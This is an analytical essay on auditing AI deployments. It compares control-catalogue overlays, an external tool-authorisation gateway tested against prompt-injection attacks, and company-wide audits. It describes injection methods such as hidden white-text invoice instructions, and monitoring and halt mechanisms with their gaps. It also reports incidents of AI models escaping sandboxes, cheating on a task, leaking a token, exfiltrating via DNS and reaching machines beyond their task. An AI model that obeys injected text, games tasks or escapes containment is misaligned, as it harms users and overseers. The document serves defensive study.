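The table has two rows for prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types the malicious instructions, and in indirect injection, the model picks them up from a web page or another source. Both rows list malicious code protection, system monitoring and input validation. The direct row adds access enforcement, and the indirect row adds least privilege, review of audit records and access restrictions for change. The "AI model" column is empty in both rows, although the weakness is in the model. This is defensible, because no control in SP 800-53 would repair the model, but controls on the platform around it can limit the damage. Least privilege is probably the most useful entry, because it restricts what an agent can do even if every filter fails.

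Malicious code protection is a poorer fit. Antivirus software can often recognise known malicious files, but an injected instruction may be an ordinary sentence. Kressel and colleagues concede under residual risk that the controls can do only so much, because injected prompts can come from any source the organisation doesn't control. They add that a prompt that looks harmless may exploit a flaw nobody knows about.

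SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions for assessors, arranged by control and system element, with fill-in-the-blank model answers. Some would produce useful evidence, such as the question about what permissions each plugin has and how the organisation manages them. Another useful question covers what a log records about access to a model, and the answer must include at least the time, the person and the action. Other questions can be answered without providing useful evidence. For example, the model answer to the question about which mechanisms scan for indirect prompt injections just restates the question with a blank for their names, and an organisation could fill in any product. The questions are meant to help an assessor plan, and the formal assessment that follows can include tests, but a hurried assessor might stop at the interview.

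Another complication arises when one organisation uses a model hosted by another. Kressel and colleagues advise treating most controls on an AI service as hybrid, meaning that the customer meets part of each requirement and the provider meets the rest. The two have to agree on exactly who meets which part. For instance, a customer can decide which of its staff may use a hosted model, but it cannot check who at the provider can read the weights.

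SAFE-AI marks 100 SP 800-53 controls as affected by AI. Of these, 78 are in NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, seven are only in the high-impact baseline, and 15 are in neither. These figures support the claim that most of the work is familiar, but much of it may still need doing, because an organisation may have applied least privilege to its staff without ever considering an agent's permissions. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, is one of the seven controls that NIST requires only at high impact, so an agency could meet the whole moderate baseline without anyone having tested its AI system in this way.

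Kressel and colleagues limit themselves to security, so some harms that worry frontier AI companies hardly appear. They reproduce NIST's list of twelve AI risks, which begins with help in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no row of their own table covers that risk. The table also seems to have grown partly out of document processing at a tax agency. One row lists altered documents as a threat to Google's DocumentAI, and another lists tax forms that bypass an "IRS gatekeeper". A company that hosts a frontier model would therefore need to add to the table.

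### NIST's own overlays

NIST has meanwhile been preparing official overlays, though slowly. Its plan has five use cases:

- using and adapting generative AI, such as a chat assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, it became COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The five use cases changed only in wording, and NIST did not alter documents it had already issued.

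In January 2026, NIST expected to publish two drafts for public comment by the end of June, one explaining the method and the other covering predictive AI. Volumes on generative AI, developers and agents would follow, in that order, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri still expected a related cybersecurity profile for AI that summer, along with guidance on overlays, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). But the project page, updated in October, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. No public draft was available for generative AI, agents or developers, the three areas that matter most for a frontier deployment.

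In its outline, NIST (2026) starts with a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and maps each attack to controls in SP 800-53. It assumes the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and then tailors the controls to a use case. Each control in the overlay lists the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so an auditor can trace a requirement back to a threat. The 2014 method derived checklist items from threats in much the same way.

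The outline gives 11 sample controls in detail, five of them from the moderate baseline. NIST plans to add explanatory guidance to all 11. It also plans to fill in a blank in the vulnerability scanning control, so that scans take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals. It plans no change to the wording of any of the 11 requirements, and such small differences support the case for overlays.

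The new guidance can still be useful. For least privilege, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate, unshared identities, and limiting service accounts to specific data, models and computers. An auditor could check this in an afternoon by listing the accounts and testing each on something it should not reach. The guidance on detecting unauthorised commands is less convincing. NIST recommends inspecting incoming data for system commands, much as defenders look for SQL injection. That should work for the predictive systems in the outline, which forecast machine failures and screen job applicants. A chat model is harder to protect this way because almost any sentence can act as a command.

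NIST still has time to address this. It has asked for suggestions of controls missing from SP 800-53, and in November 2026 it published a new draft of the attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). The draft, open for comment until 18 December, focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). The agent overlays could use that index. Misuse may not get the same attention, because the overlays' stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, and a customer who asks for help with a fraud may threaten none of these. For developers, NIST proposes linking SP 800-53 to its draft guidance on misuse, but only if resources allow.

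### The SL5 standard

The most demanding overlay protects model weights from the strongest attackers. Its name comes from the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND mapped 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated state operations. A level therefore describes whom a company can keep out, which is more informative than the number of controls it has.

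The Task Force, a nonprofit effort, published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, backed by a state's infrastructure and able to spend several years and up to $1 billion on the attack. The standard is meant to enable frontier companies to withstand such an attack by 2028 or 2029. Current or former security chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, though the draft does not imply that any of them endorses all of it.

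Thiergart and colleagues chose an SP 800-53 overlay because high-security organisations already use that catalogue, companies that follow it could adopt an overlay more easily, and the format shows what is new. They reproduce NIST's wording for each control, fill in the blanks and add guidance. For dual authorisation, for example, they require at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips, and it assumes that most controls from existing high-security baselines are already in place.

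The design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave it. If that limit were one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. An auditor can easily test the limit by sending a large harmless file and timing it. For AI chips, the standard requires companies to test a sample before accepting a delivery. They must confirm that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. An auditor could record each result as a pass or a fail.

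The SP 800-53 catalogue has no direct equivalent of the requirements for buildings, including shielding against radio emissions, so Thiergart and colleagues took them from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. More importantly for an audit of a hosted model, the isolated network is for training and for use inside the company. It could not include an API gateway that takes requests from the internet. Meeting the standard would protect weights held in the enclaves, but would not show whether a copy of the model that serves customers elsewhere is secure.

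In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues are unusually frank about threats that no mechanism adequately addresses. One is adversarial content, meaning data made to poison a model, break its safeguards or mislead it. SP 800-53 already has a suitable control, AC-4(15), which requires an organisation to inspect information passing between security domains and block whatever is not allowed. The control leaves the prohibited content to be specified, and Thiergart and colleagues list poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples. They say that detecting these robustly is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The standard calls for a separate staging area, automated screening, human review of quarantined data, and more research. But people are required to review only data that the screening flags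 or cannot process, so well-disguised content could pass through without human review.

This requirement is the clearest example of how a catalogue can specify a control without explaining how to build it. The requirement took one line to write because NIST had left a suitable blank to fill in, but nobody yet knows how to build something that meets it.

Another gap is composition attacks, which smuggle out data by combining individually authorised operations. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in chips that verify the sequence of tasks as well as each task, and in restricting work to larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole. They also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites. Models that try to sabotage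 research or copy themselves out count as a kind of insider threat, and many defences against state attackers would help against them. The draft has no measures specific to such models, though later versions probably will.

### A checklist with 199 items

A worked example shows how much an existing threat list contributes to an AI audit and where the new work lies. Take the hosted deployment with its eight components, and suppose that data flows between them along nine connections:

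- gateway to account service
- gateway to classifier
- classifier to inference server
- inference server to tool server
- tool server to document store
- inference server to document store
- weight store to inference server
- inference server to log pipeline
- gateway to log pipeline

All eight components are services or applications, so they belong on the system layer of the 2014 model. For that layer, Khlevnoy and Shchurov listed 13 threats to components, including malicious software and message replay, and five threats to data flows. Applying these threats unchanged to the AI deployment's eight components and nine data flows gives 8 × 13 + 9 × 5 = 149 items.

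The old list misses some threats that are specific to AI, so suppose the auditor adds six. Four affect components:

- Elicited harmful help: a user gets the model to assist with something dangerous or criminal.
- Poisoned data or memory: somebody plants material that changes how the model behaves later.
- Model copying through queries: somebody collects enough answers to train an imitation.
- Excess tool permissions: an agent can do more through a tool than its task or its user's rights justify.

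The other two affect flows. The first is instructions hidden in data, which is the usual route for prompt injection. The second is a sequence of actions that are each permitted but together do harm.

| Threats | Component items | Flow items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2014 list | 8 × 13 = 104 | 9 × 5 = 45 | 149 |
| Added for AI | 8 × 4 = 32 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 50 |
| Together | 8 × 17 = 136 | 9 × 7 = 63 | 199 |

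Three quarters of the checklist comes from a list unrelated to AI, roughly as supporters of existing catalogues would predict. SAFE-AI has rows close to four of the six additions, namely data poisoning, model exposure, excessive agency and indirect prompt injection. Its row on direct prompt injection covers part of a fifth, elicited harmful help, but it has no row devoted to the sixth, combinations of permitted actions.

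The auditor can strike out some of the 199 items and may have to add others. For example, elicited harmful help is a relevant threat for the inference server and the classifier but not for the weight store, which doesn't respond to prompts. The diagram shows no direct connection from the classifier to the log pipeline. If the classifier does send its flags there directly, that adds a tenth flow and seven more items. The diagram also has no line from the gateway straight to the inference server, so the checklist has no item for checking whether some requests skip the classifier.

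Here are five of the items, filled in with a possible mechanism and a test.

| Item | Mechanism | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Message replay, API gateway | A one-time number in each signed request | Record a valid request and send it again |
| Excess tool permissions, tool server | A check of every call against the user's own rights | Call the tool as a user who may not read a certain file |
| Elicited harmful help, classifier | The classifier's block on harmful requests | Send a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests and count both kinds of error |
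| Instructions hidden in data, document store to inference server | A filter on retrieved documents | Plant documents that tell an agent to email a dummy file to a test address |
| Permitted actions combined, inference server to tool server | Labels that follow confidential data through a session | Read a labelled file with one tool and post a summary of it with another |

The replay item is easy to audit. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about AI to see whether the gateway refuses the second copy of the request. If the gateway accepts any request with a valid key, as a simple design might, the auditor can record that a mechanism is missing.

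The tool server is only slightly harder to audit. The auditor can call the tool from a short program, without the model, so the result doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Covering the checklist item takes many such calls. With 12 tools and five kinds of user there are 60 combinations, and each may need one call that should succeed and another that should fail. An agent also needs narrower permissions than its user, because a user who may delete files might not want an agent to delete them while summarising a report.

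Testing the classifier produces two rates, which don't by themselves settle whether it passes. Suppose it blocks 490 of 500 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 25 of 5,000 ordinary ones. Missing 2 percent might be tolerable for insults but alarming for biological weapons, where one good answer could be enough. Someone has to choose a pass mark before the test, and if the catalogue leaves that value blank for the organisation to fill in, the company under audit chooses its own. The SL5 standard similarly lets organisations set detection thresholds through their own risk assessments. The auditor also needs people who can write realistic harmful requests and recognise a dangerous answer, which few security assessors have learned to do.

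A single email to the test address is enough for the planted documents to prove that the filter fails. If no email goes out, the auditor has learned about the wordings they tried but little about others. They could determine more firmly whether the mail tool would ever send a confidential file to an outside address, but that is a narrower question about permissions at the tool server and belongs to another item.

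The entry for combinations of permitted actions is the hardest to fill in. Suppose an agent may read invoices and write to a folder it shares with a supplier. The SP 800-53 control AC-4, information flow enforcement, covers this case in principle, and a system could meet it by labelling the invoices and refusing to write anything derived from them to the folder. The label must still apply when the model paraphrases the invoices, so the safest rule is to label everything the agent writes in the session after reading them. That would block much legitimate work, and it would not stop combinations that leak no labelled data, such as a series of small payments each within the agent's limit. For those, the auditor may have to leave the mechanism blank and describe the residual risk.

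Only 26 of the checklist's 199 items come from the threats behind the last three entries in the table. A company could satisfy the other 173 items (87 percent) and still have no reliable protection against a user who wants help with a crime, a document containing instructions to an agent, or a series of permitted steps that together cause harm.

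## The case for relying on checks outside the model

Those last 26 items all depend on how a model or a classifier reacts to text. Supporters of checks outside the model think no amount of testing will settle them. They would pair threats only with the ordinary software around the model, where a rule has a definite answer. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) treats the model as "an untrusted emitter of requests". An auditor taking this approach assumes that an attacker has completely deceived the agent, asks what the agent could then do, and tests whether the surrounding software would stop it.

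This view rests on the fact that a check outside the model can have far fewer possible inputs than the model itself. A permission check might depend on a person's role, a tool and an action, so a tester can try every combination. A model's behaviour depends on everything it reads. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and nobody can say in advance what the model should do with each of them.

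### Eight attacks on fifteen models

Kodathala tested how well models protect themselves against attacks from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had access to email, chat, files and a command line. Kodathala classed seven of the study's 11 cases as failures of identity or authorisation, in which an agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something that no authorised person had requested.

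Kodathala adapted eight scenarios, ran each five times on 15 models, and counted a model as failing a scenario if it made the dangerous tool call even once. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while its Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused three each. A safety classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks as unsafe, because they read like ordinary requests.

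Newer models may well refuse more, but a second experiment suggests why an auditor still couldn't write their behaviour down as a rule. Kodathala put one instruction to leak data in the middle of a harmless log and lengthened the log from about 500 tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word) to about 48,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at the shortest length and obeyed at the three longer ones. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed at 4,000 tokens but refused at 500, 16,000 and 48,000, so a tester who had tried only those last three lengths would have passed it.

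### How a tool call gets permission

aiAuthZ is a gateway, a program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. It runs off the agent's host, on a separate machine for which the agent has no password, so a deceived agent can't rewrite the rules. Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to pay the morning's invoices. Before any money moves, a system of this kind goes through six steps.

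1. Identity. The gateway establishes who is asking. The clerk's software signs each message with a secret key, and the signature covers the clerk's name, the session, the content, the time and a one-time number. The gateway rejects a message if the signature is wrong, if it has seen the number before, or if the time is more than 300 seconds off.
2. Delegated credential. The agent needs proof that it is acting for the clerk. The clerk's password would be a poor choice, since it works for anything at any time. In aiAuthZ, each tool call must cite the clerk's most recent verified message, which expires after a set period.
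3. Scope. The proof should cover the task and nothing more. If *U* is the set of actions open to the user and *T* the set that the task needs, the agent should have only *U* ∩ *T*, the actions in both. Rules in aiAuthZ mainly follow the user's role, so an operator who wants limits for each task has to write them separately.
4. Policy decision. The gateway checks whether the clerk's role may use the tool, then whether the details of the call are acceptable, such as the file path, web address or recipient. Finally it checks how often the tool has run recently. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
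5. Enforcement. Something has to stop the call after a refusal. By default, aiAuthZ returns a verdict and relies on the runtime, the program that runs the agent, to obey it. In an optional mode the gateway forwards approved calls itself and adds the secret keys for outside services only at that point, so the agent's machine never holds them.
6. Log. The gateway records each decision with its reason. Every entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controlled the whole database could still rewrite all of it, unless the operator keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

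An auditor can test all six without the model, for example by citing an expired message. The test should run on the real installation. If an operator spreads the gateway over several servers that don't share their record of one-time numbers, one server will accept a message that another has already received.

The gateway also has to be the only route to the tools. Kodathala connected it to two agent runtimes and left their built-in tools for commands, files and the web switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Operators can prevent this by switching off the duplicate tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all secret keys on the gateway's side. Kodathala supplies a program that looks for leftover tools in the configuration of common runtimes, but operators decide whether to run it.

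### A table with 60 answers

The policy in step 4 can be written as a table before testing. If contractors, clerks and managers all use the accounts agent, and each of its five tools allows four actions (read, create, edit and delete), there are 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 items. The table lists the calls that should succeed, and every other call should fail.

| Tool | Contractor | Clerk | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
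| Mailbox | read, create | read, create, delete | read, create, delete |
| Invoice store | read | read, create, edit | read, create, edit |
| Supplier register | none | read | read, create, edit |
| Payment system | none | read, create | read, create, edit, delete |
| Shared folder | read, create | read, create, edit | read, create, edit, delete |

Of the 60 items, 34 are "allow" and 26 are "deny". A short script can attempt all 60 calls on dummy data and compare the results with the table.

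Now suppose the developer connected all five tools through a single service account with a manager's rights, because that was the quickest way to get everything working. A contractor's agent can then do 17 things instead of five, and a clerk's agent can do 17 instead of 12. The script reports 17 calls (12 + 5) that should have failed but succeeded. One of them is serious because the supplier register holds bank details, and a clerk's agent that can edit it could redirect every later payment to a supplier.

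Companies sometimes give agents more access than a task needs. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a missing resource during internal work and began logging in to its owner's other running machines for no good reason. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI judged the episode to be of low severity, but a new monitoring system missed it when the company replayed it. Permissions therefore kept the model out of other employees' machines without relying on the monitor, but the limits on its access for the task were too wide or missing.

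Secret keys that an agent can access cause similar problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Other agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. Keeping keys on the gateway would prevent leaks like that of the GitHub token, but it would not stop agents from using keys that are already public.

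A table of this size is a simplification because each item assumes one answer for all the data behind a tool. If clerks may read invoices only from their own department, each item needs one version for that department's data and another for everyone else's, which doubles the table to 120 items. Real policies have many such distinctions, which make the table longer, but somebody can still look up the answer to every item.

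### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler can write to the billing file because it records charges for its own use. A user who has no access to that file asks the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The operating system allows this because it checks the compiler's permissions, not the user's.

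An agent can make the same mistake with an invoice. The clerk asks it to pay the morning's invoices, and one of them contains an instruction in white text to use a different bank account. The agent obeys and creates the payment. The gateway approves the call because the clerk's signature is genuine, the message is recent, and the table allows clerks to create payments. The gateway correctly checked that the clerk may create a payment, but the table doesn't record who chose the account. Whoever wrote the invoice chose it, and that person has no role in the table.

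A system could therefore pass all 60 tests and still send money to thieves. Kodathala accepts this limit. Identity checks stop an attacker other than the user, such as a stranger in a shared chat who claims to be the boss. If an injected instruction runs under the user's own authority, only the rules on the details and frequency of calls restrain it. Agents with tools generally have this problem. Chu traces every tool-layer attack in the survey to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which is close to the confused deputy problem.

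More detailed rules can block some of the attacks that simpler rules miss. The gateway could refuse any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier register, which would stop the white-text attack and give the auditor another definite item to test. A dishonest registered supplier could still hide an instruction to pay its own invoice twice. Limiting the amount or matching it against the purchase order would make that harder. Each new rule leaves an attacker fewer options, but only if someone thinks of the rule before the attack.

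### Keeping instructions apart from data

Some designs try to prevent the confusion itself. CaMeL, which Kodathala describes among earlier defences, turns the user's request into an explicit program before untrusted text can affect the plan. For the clerk's request, the program might read each invoice, extract the amount and the account, and create a payment. White text in an invoice could change a value the program extracts, but it couldn't add a step, such as emailing the supplier list to a stranger. CaMeL also labels data with capabilities, which determine what a tool may do with it, so a payment tool could refuse an account number that came from an invoice.

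Such a plan suits tasks whose steps are known at the start. It works poorly when the user says "deal with whatever the landlord's email asks for", because the steps are then meant to come from the untrusted text.

Progent, another earlier design, checks each tool call against rules written in a small language. IsolateGPT runs each application in its own isolated instance. Kodathala objects that all three enforce their rules inside the agent's process, or at least within the area that an attacker can influence through the model. The objection is plausible, but Kodathala ran no direct comparison with CaMeL or Progent, so *aiAuthZ* does not show how much security the separate machine adds.

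In the aiAuthZ experiment, no attack reached a tool on any of the 15 models. This follows from the set-up, which always identified the caller as someone other than the agent's owner and reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and concludes only that the outcome was the same whichever model made the call. That conclusion is useful to an auditor because a company that swaps models doesn't have to repeat the permission tests. The check also took no more than 0.03 milliseconds, while the model itself took one to 12 seconds.

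In another experiment, Kodathala compared three sets of rules on the nine Agents of Chaos cases that involve authorisation or excessive use of resources. The full design stopped all nine. Rules that checked the details of each tool call, but not who sent each message, stopped four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner also needed, so these rules had to allow or forbid it for both. Delegation tokens, which prove that someone passed authority to the agent, stopped none without further rules. Kodathala rebuilt the logic of the two weaker designs from published systems rather than running their code, so the comparison shows what each part of the design contributes but is only weak evidence of how the published systems perform.

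The hardest test for a permission check is an injection that runs under the user's own authority, as in the invoice case. To test this, Kodathala used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark, and added a rule that money could go only to known payees.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
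| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But no attack fully succeeded with or without the gateway, so the success rates could not show a benefit. The rule also stopped one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent. That one payment accounts for the whole drop, which implies that there were only about five ordinary tasks. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of rule interferes with legitimate work, but it included too few tasks to estimate reliably how often that happens.

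Spotlighting, a different defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, did worse. On Gemini 3 Flash, two of 20 attacks succeeded with spotlighting and none without it. That is too few attacks to establish a rate, but the marking did not guarantee protection.

### OpenAI's offline training and halt order

OpenAI put hard limits around whole research clusters in autumn 2026. That July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models had got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages, and agents that were meant to be isolated from one another left messages in that service.

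OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains what the company changed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reasoning is that research has not reached the point where alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can prevent harm on its own. OpenAI therefore runs frontier training without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from outside. The SL5 standard applies the same idea to model weights through isolated enclaves.

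Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that one aim of the redesign is to keep a takeover of a single job or supporting service from automatically giving wider access to the network. A tester could check this by starting with control of the package service, which the models in effect had in July, and trying to reach the rest of the network.

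OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how this works. A monitor, itself a model, finds a problem and sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine caches recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again.

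An outside auditor could check this in a day. They would start some harmless jobs, order each to stop, and measure how long it took to produce its last output. Then they would switch Control Room off and confirm that everything halts. Since the refusal happens in the inference engine, the result doesn't depend on whether each researcher remembered to build a stop function into a program.

Such drills are worth running. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in a supposedly offline environment used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came within 15 minutes, but TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

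The 35 seconds also exclude detection time, since they are counted from when a person or program decides to intervene. If detection took 15 minutes again, the agent would have 15 minutes and 35 seconds to act. The order stops the model from producing output, but a script that the agent has already started could keep running unless another mechanism stops it.

"No internet access" is also a definite property, but testers can't confirm it as they can a time limit, because it is a claim about every possible path. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to look for ways out. Among other things, they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and channels between isolated tasks. The failures in July and September both went through services that the clusters needed for ordinary work. Each discovery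 gave the engineers something specific to repair, which a model's occasional bad answer does not, but none showed that no other paths remained. The claim that outside checks give definite answers is therefore much stronger for a permission table or a halt order than for the isolation of a large network.

### The price of strict limits

Critics object that strict boundaries remove much of an agent's value. People want an agent because it can handle things nobody listed in advance, such as a new supplier, an unfamiliar website or a file in the wrong folder. An agent restricted to known payees, sites and folders is close to an ordinary script.

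OpenAI's own practice gives the objection some support. Before a public release, employees use a model for real work outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and from then on relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. The isolation weakens at about the point where the agent starts to do useful work. OpenAI also notes that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its models, so one can infer little about a hosted deployment from the isolation of a training cluster.

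Supporters can reply that a limit doesn't have to be equally strict for every action. An agent could read widely and still need permission to pay, delete or publish. The gateway can also ask the user about an action instead of simply allowing or blocking it. If it had asked about the new payee in the AgentDojo test, the legitimate payment could have gone through. Suppose an accounts agent makes 200 payments a month, ten of them to new payees. A clerk could answer questions about those ten in a few minutes, and the other 190 would need no attention.

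Human approval works while there are few requests and the person can tell which ones to approve. In the AgentDojo test, the attacker's account resembled that of a real payee, and a busy clerk might well approve the payment. OpenAI uses a looser version in its coding tool Codex, where a feature called Auto-Review sends operations that look risky back to the employee. This interrupts people less than a fixed list would, but it relies on a judgement about what looks risky, which brings back the uncertainty that the outside check was supposed to remove.

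Relying on the model for protection can also make the agent less useful. Fable 5 resisted every attack in the banking test, but it completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, with or without the gateway. Kodathala doesn't explain why. If the model stopped work whenever it noticed an injection, anyone who could plant a sentence in a document could halt the agent. A payee list blocks only payments to anyone not on it, and the company can see which payments it blocks and change the list.

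For agents that spend money, change records or send data out, the reply seems good enough to justify a firm check on the few actions that are hard to undo. The check does little against a series of permitted calls that are harmful together, which Kodathala lists among the gateway's limits. It also does nothing against harm that needs no tool, such as when a hosted model tells a user how to make a poison, because the gateway has no tool call to block.

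## The case for auditing whole companies and their safety claims

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. An auditor could have tested every part of OpenAI's public service that month without finding the problem, because it arose elsewhere in the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites the incident in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) as a reason to let outsiders work inside AI companies. It points out that outsiders have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, when the model may already have done harm internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

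Supporters of company-wide audits argue that a single deployment is too small a unit to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It proposes that independent experts, with deep access to non-public information, verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the inquiry if they found something suspicious. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would gain work from the proposal. They also have direct experience of what companies withhold.

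### Correct findings that mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as theft of weights or customer data
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

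They compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. Existing control catalogues cover information security thoroughly but cover the other three categories much less.

A correct finding about one part of a company can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. One is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-known system and assumes that the others resemble it. But a company may also run internal research models, previews for partners and tools with wider permissions than its public product. For example, a test of the classifiers on Anthropic's ordinary customer service would have missed its feedback platforms.

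"Configuration drift" occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. For example, somebody may connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Even without any later change, an auditor can examine the wrong configuration by testing a trial version whose settings differ from those that customers get.

A third error is to assume that safe components make a safe system. For example, an agent can combine tool calls that are harmless separately into a harmful action. An auditor who tested only the model could also overstate the risk, since strong controls may make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

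The remaining error, "boundary mismatch", is judging a company's security by its public interface. The interface may have good authentication and usage limits while the stored model weights are poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues write that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

Supporters of checklists could avoid some of these errors by drawing a better system diagram. Portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch both come from leaving something off the diagram, and configuration drift comes from using an old one. But even the company may not know what the diagram should include, as Anthropic showed when it omitted its feedback platforms.

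To find such omissions, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, or 3 million chip-days of computing in a 30-day month, but its records account for only 2.4 million. The missing 600,000 chip-days could run 20,000 chips all month. The gap could come from repairs, idle time or an undisclosed training run.

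Governance includes who decides to release a model and what happens when safety staff object. Auditors need to know this partly to judge the other evidence. If the team that wants to release a model also writes the report on its risks, an auditor should read that report more sceptically. Interviews can also reveal habits of cutting corners that aren't documented.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors cannot examine everything in a few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions. A higher level doesn't mean the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

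| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through an API and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Sampled logs, repeated tests, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
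| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give loose, highly uncertain cost estimates and sample conclusions for each level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own capability tests give the same results when repeated and that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At AAL-4, even if a company had tried to cheat, the auditor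 could confirm whether it had kept to agreed limits.

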